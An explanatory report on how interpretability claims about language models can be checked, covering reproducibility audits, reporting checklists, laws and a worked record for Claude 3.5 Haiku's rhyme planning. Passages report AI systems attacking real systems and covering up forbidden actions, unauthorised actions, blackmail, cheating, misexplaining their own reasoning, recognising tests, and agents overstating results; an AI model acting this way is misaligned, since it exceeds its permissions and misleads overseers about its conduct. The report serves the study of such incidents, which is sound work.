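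Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four such incidents. In three, Claude models got into real systems during security tests because of a misconfigured test environment. In the fourth, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions using internet access that the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it. In all four, the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so an explanation of what happened inside them would not describe the product with its safeguards on.

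Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier. In a talk about it, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests as an influence.

The new priorities affect the kind of evidence readers can expect. An investigation of one incident explains what one checkpoint did in one situation. It can help greatly in fixing the fault, as finding the untranslated training data did, without supporting any general claim about Claude. But these investigations start from things that models actually did, so they avoid one source of selection in the Haiku study, where prompts were included partly because the method worked on them.

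### Privileged access and the developer's interest

Outsiders could not have done most of this work. Tracing the language switching required early checkpoints and the training data, and measuring how often Claude seemed to suspect it was being tested during ordinary use required access to users' conversations. Developers usually have the best evidence about a closed model's internals, and often the only evidence.

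The developer also stands to gain commercially. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI's opacity keeps it out of many financial and safety-critical applications, so a company that can explain its models could expect more customers. Interpretability has commercial value for Anthropic's rivals too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

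The studies report unflattering behavior by Claude, including blackmail, cheating and giving a wrong explanation of how it adds numbers. Anthropic's interest in the results seems more likely to affect claims about the methods than to make the findings about Claude flattering.

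## What must a report state so that others can check a claim?

Publishing code and data with an interpretability result does not guarantee that other people can check it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 30 interpretability projects, each with code and a written account. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure.

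AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects. In ten, an agent tried to reproduce a known result, such as the indirect-object circuit, and in another ten it investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were repositories that human researchers had published, including the one for Gurnee and colleagues' universal neurons. The headline figures therefore don't estimate how often published papers fail.

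The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, was also an AI agent. It worked through a checklist under three headings:

- Coherence: whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the researchers carried out their plan, and whether they justified their choices and reported uncertainty.
- Reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether a fresh attempt, made without sight of the original report, gives results within 5% of the original.
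- Generalisability: whether the finding holds in at least one example on a new model and one on new data, and whether a new method works on a similar task.

MechEvalAgent checked each project three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed in any run. A single failed item, even a minor one, put a project in the headline count. Copying a block of code instead of writing a reusable function could count as a failure, although the human judges agreed with the agent about such repetition only 30% to 40% of the time.

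The human-written repositories did only slightly better on average, passing 78.9% of the checks, compared with 75.0% for the AI replications and 75.7% for the open questions. More than 90% of the 30 repositories, or at least 28, had a reproducibility failure, so at least eight of the ten human-written ones did. The gap was much wider on coherence. None of the 20 AI projects passed the check on reporting uncertainty, so they account for 20 of the 24 coherence failures, and the human-written repositories account for the other four.

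Some failures were serious. A human-written repository for erasing concepts from a model had no code for two of the paper's analyses, including the test of whether the erasure withstood attacks. Another repository contained a notebook that would not open. One AI agent concluded that its results strongly supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples, so MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it reran the analysis.

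All the failures to generalise were in human-written repositories. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to their choice of tasks, since people's demonstration code was often tailored to one architecture and the AI agents' tasks were not. A pass on a new model is also weak evidence that a finding generalises, because one example was enough to pass. In some cases MechEvalAgent checked only whether the early layers of the new model had the same general function, which the human judges considered insufficient. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often findings carry over to new models.

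MechEvalAgent agreed with the human judges on more than 80% of items. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 others. Three of the study's authors served as judges, one per project, and some of the 51 reflect different readings of the checklist. When the researchers took away the agent's access to the code, or its ability to run it, the agent had to rely more on the written report, and its agreement with the judges fell to about 45%. The judges needed 2.2 hours per project on average, and over three hours for human-written repositories, which is more time than most peer reviewers can spend running code.

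### Proposals for auditing

Lan and colleagues want the field to build a system for auditing its results, with review continuing after publication. Researchers would use a shared platform to post failed replications, objections to a single plot and half-finished results, which now get lost in forum threads and private messages. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge. Each claim would also link to the plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on, so people following the claim would get a warning if an assumption turned out to be false.

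Other fields have standards for reporting and rating evidence. In 2001 biologists published MIAME, a list of the minimum information a paper should give so that others can check a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. In medicine, the GRADE system is used to rate how certain the evidence behind a recommendation is. Interpretability has no accepted equivalent of either. MIAME spread partly because journals made it a condition of publication. That would be harder in interpretability, because companies publish many of the best-known results on their own websites.

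Lan and colleagues invent a study to show what an audit could catch. The study examines a model that flags possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The auditors identify the checkpoint, inspect the prompts, confirm that the corrupted prompts are realistic and reproduce the main plots. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they recompute the results as the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components that looked important have no effect or the opposite effect.

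A patch can raise a label's probability without changing the logit difference between two labels, because both can gain probability from other words. Suppose that a patch raises the probabilities of "urgent" and "non-urgent" from 20% each to 40% each. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the logit difference is still $\ln(0.4/0.4) = 0$. The patch made the model more likely to give one of the two labels without favouring either. The auditors could find this fault because the study stated its metric.

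Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, because an audit misses whatever its designers didn't think to test. They want guidelines to set minimum requirements, not to certify that a study is correct, and they advise against trusting an audit system until people have tested it in practice. Their own platform is still a proposal and has no users. They hope public profiles showing a researcher's reviews and replications would attract people to reviewing and replication, which now earn little credit.

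Lin and Liu have a narrower proposal, which they want conferences to add to their checklists. The abstract would state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text would list the assumptions, give a test or possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Besides examining ten papers closely, Lin and Liu report an audit of 30 papers by two coders. Neither coder found a section devoted to such assumptions. Depending on how disagreements were resolved, 19 to 26 papers offered a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating what else had to be true for the score to provide it. But the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. The close examination of ten papers is better evidence of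 whether papers include one. Lin and Liu also accept that authors could fill the new sections with boilerplate, a concern much like Lan and colleagues' worry about false rigour.

### What checklists and laws already require

| Document | Who completes it | What it covers | Does it require evidence from a model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors of conference papers | Assumptions of theoretical results, reproducibility, uncertainty, limitations | No, though it applies to papers about internals |
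| Model card | Developers, usually by choice | Version, intended use, performance on different groups | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers, mainly for regulators | Architecture, size, training, testing | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments, outside evaluations | No |

The *Paper Checklist* for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors whether they stated all their assumptions, but only for theoretical results. Authors who infer a circuit from patching experiments can therefore answer honestly without stating their causal assumptions. They have room to state them, because the nine-page limit excludes the checklist and technical appendices. For work on closed models, the checklist does say that other researchers should have some path to reproducing or verifying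 the results.

Replications have had a better outlet since 2026, when NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running venue for such studies, an official track. NeurIPS also accepts negative results in a separate category, but it sets a high bar for significance and originality. A report showing only that a circuit did not appear in another model might not meet that bar.

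Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents to accompany released models. Their template focuses on how well a model performs, for whom and under what conditions. Chatbot developers have since expanded the idea into system cards. Anthropic's system cards have included experiments on activations, which the original template did not call for.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Lan and colleagues point out that it's unclear how much transparency this takes. A company could probably comply without examining activations. Developers of general-purpose models must also document how they built and tested them, but most of that documentation goes to regulators and to companies that build on the models, not to the public.

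The California Legislature intended *California SB 53* (2025) to make the developers of the most advanced models more transparent. These developers must publish reports summarising a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments, third-party evaluations and safeguards, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Under *SB 53*, large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch".

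A developer could satisfy both laws without reporting an experiment on a model's internals. Neither law lists the details that an outsider would need in order to check such an experiment if the developer cited one in a risk assessment.

### A minimal record

In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK parliamentary committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, a claim that Sharkey and colleagues call false. The sentence they quote doesn't name a model, experiment or result, so the committee had nothing specific to check.

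The 13 fields below would give readers something to check. The fields that identify the model mostly follow *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), which recommends that social scientists disclose a language model's exact version and any further training, adapters or quantization. Fields marked "Synthesis" do not appear separately in any of the cited lists. They are included because of the failures shown beside them.

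| Field | Failure that it would expose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dated version | Someone repeats the test on a newer snapshot with the same name | *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness* |
| Training stage | A finding about a base model passes for one about the assistant | *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness* |
| Released checkpoint or not | An unreleased snapshot's 22% blackmail rate passes for the product's | Synthesis |
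| Precision | A probe's alarm threshold is wrong for a quantized copy | *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness* |
| System prompt | A mechanism found on bare text is inactive under a product's instructions | Synthesis |
| Inputs and how researchers chose them | The first 20 examples stand in for the whole dataset | Lan and colleagues |
| Location | A replication fails because it examined a different layer or token | Lan and colleagues |
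| Method settings | Adding noise makes a fact look more localised than swapping prompts does | Lan and colleagues |
| Metric | Heads look specific to arithmetic by log-probability but not by wrong answers | Lan and colleagues |
| Effect size and uncertainty | A circuit that retains −4.2% of performance counts as strong support | NeurIPS, Bai and colleagues |
| Controls | A head seems to carry "add", but a control without that difference has the same effect | Quirke, Lan and colleagues |
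| Negative cases | Success on a quarter of prompts looks like the usual result | Lan and colleagues |
| Other models tried | Readers hear about the model where it worked and not the one where it failed | Synthesis |

The controls have to test the specific claim. If the claim is that a component "selects the operation" but the study's record lists only "random baseline" under controls, a reader can see that the study lacks a transfer test like Quirke's.

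How much each field matters depends on the claim. A product's system prompt is irrelevant to the claim that a certain direction exists in Qwen2.5-7B. For a journalist who wants to apply that finding to the product, the first five fields matter most. Entering "unknown" is also useful, because it shows readers which comparisons they can't make.

Filling in all 13 fields does not make an experiment good. The invented heart-attack study would still have used the wrong metric if every field had been filled in. Peer review isn't a substitute for the record either, since the two conflicting studies of group theory had both passed it. Barez and colleagues helpfully colour-code the citations in their survey to show which works have not had formal peer review.

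### The record for a claim about rhymes

The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes is a good test of the record, because Lindsey and colleagues reported the experiment in unusual detail and the claim is easy to exaggerate.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dated version | Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024 |
| Training stage | Post-trained |
| Released checkpoint or not | Released, and in use as a product at the time |
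| Precision | Unclear |
| System prompt | None; the model completed a bare couplet |
| Inputs and how researchers chose them | One couplet, published partly because the method worked on it, and a random sample of 25 other poems |
| Location | Features active at the line break before the second line |
| Method settings | Tracing in a stand-in model with 30 million features, then suppressing or replacing features in the original |
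| Metric | Whether the line ended with the inserted word |
| Effect size and uncertainty | 70% of the time; 95% interval of roughly 50% to 84% |
| Controls | The same replacement at other tokens did not change the rhyme |
| Negative cases | No planned word found in about half of the poems examined |
| Other models tried | None in this study; later, Claude Opus 4.6 on the same couplet, and a failed poetry test with another method on Qwen 3.6 27B |

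The interval is a calculation from the published percentage. For a proportion $\hat p$ observed in $n$ independent trials, a standard choice is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.7$, $n = 25$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval is 50% to 84%. But 70% of 25 is 17.5, so either the percentage is rounded or there were more than 25 trials. The researchers inserted features for two words, "rabbit" and "green". If they tried both on every poem, there were 50 trials, and the interval narrows to 56% to 81%. Two trials on the same poem are not fully independent, so the wider interval is safer. Reporting the number of successes and trials would have shown how many trials there were and whether the percentage was rounded.

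The record supports some public wordings and not others:

| Wording | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "On one couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for possible rhymes active before it wrote the line, and changing them changed the ending." | Yes | It describes the experiment |
| "Claude 3.5 Haiku can settle on a rhyme before it writes the line." | Yes | One well-tested case is enough for "can" |
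| "Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes." | No | It suggests a habit, and the evidence of planning appeared in only about half of the poems |
| "Claude 3.5 Haiku plans 70% of its rhymes." | No | The 70% is for words that researchers inserted |
| "Claude plans its rhymes." | No | It also covers versions that nobody tested |
| "Language models plan their rhymes." | No | The study covers one model, and the Qwen test failed |

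The word "plans" needs a definition even where the evidence supports using it. Joshi and colleagues list verbs such as "computes" and "encodes", and phrases such as "uses X to do Y", as wording that can imply more than an intervention establishes. "Plans" is closer to these than to safer wording such as "influences" or "is sufficient for". A writer can still use "plans" after explaining that it means a possible ending is active in advance and affects the words that follow.

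Judgments about whether a claim is worded too strongly are hard to reproduce. Joshi and colleagues estimated that 53.5% of claims could be read too strongly, based mainly on annotations by Claude Opus 4.5, with some human checks. When they ran the same model again through an automated process with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%.

### When outsiders cannot have the weights

A complete record tells an outsider what to repeat, but for Claude 3.5 Haiku nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the main experiment without its help. How much outsiders can check depends on their access:

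| Access | What outsiders could check about the rhymes | What they would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Whether the model writes couplets that rhyme | Everything about its internals |
| Published code and an open model | Whether the method works and another model has similar features | That the result on Haiku is correct |
| Supervised experiments on the closed model | Whether the result holds on couplets that outsiders choose | That the developer ran the stated model and returned all the results |
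| An audit with direct access to the weights | The tracing, the interventions and most fields of the record | The auditor, if the evidence stays confidential |

Replication on open models is the easiest check to arrange. In 2025 Anthropic released code for tracing circuits in open models, and in 2026 it released the code for the Jacobian lens. Trying to replicate a finding on an open model such as Qwen tests whether the method is sound and how widely the finding applies, but the result would not confirm or refute a claim about Claude.

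Supervised access could answer a question about Claude itself without Anthropic sharing its weights. Outsiders could send Anthropic 100 randomly chosen couplets and a rule for deciding what counts as a planned rhyme, and Anthropic could run the analysis and return every result. If half of the couplets showed planning, the 95% interval would be about 40% to 60%. Because the outsiders would choose the couplets, this would also remove the main source of selection in the original study. Anthropic has already done something similar informally, running new experiments on the J-space in response to questions from Dehaene and Naccache. Supervised access is also technically feasible, since the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, lets people run interventions remotely on large open models that they couldn't run themselves.

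An auditor with direct access could also, for example, look for other explanations of the same behaviour or check which checkpoint the researchers used. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to a model's internals and to information about how the developer trained it, and that technical, physical and legal safeguards can limit the security risks. Most current arrangements offer less. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies with the most capable models promise some independent evaluators free access to those models and their written reasoning. This access is useful for testing behaviour but not enough to trace a circuit. Even an auditor who confirms a finding would need separate evidence that customers receive the same model.

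Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Someone who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards, and a rival could copy years of work. Real conversations used as test inputs may contain personal information. Quirke notes that better ways of identifying what components do could also help people attack a model, and so published only aggregate results on simple prompts. California's law lets companies redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

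These reasons justify withholding the weights, and sometimes the exact location of a feature that a misuse monitor relies on, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding the rest of the record. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a snapshot was never released, that researchers tested 25 poems, or that half of the poems showed no sign of planning. Sharkey and colleagues point out that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest, so a blank field could hide either a trade secret or an unfavourable result. A developer that must leave a field blank can follow California's rule and state what kind of information it withheld and why.
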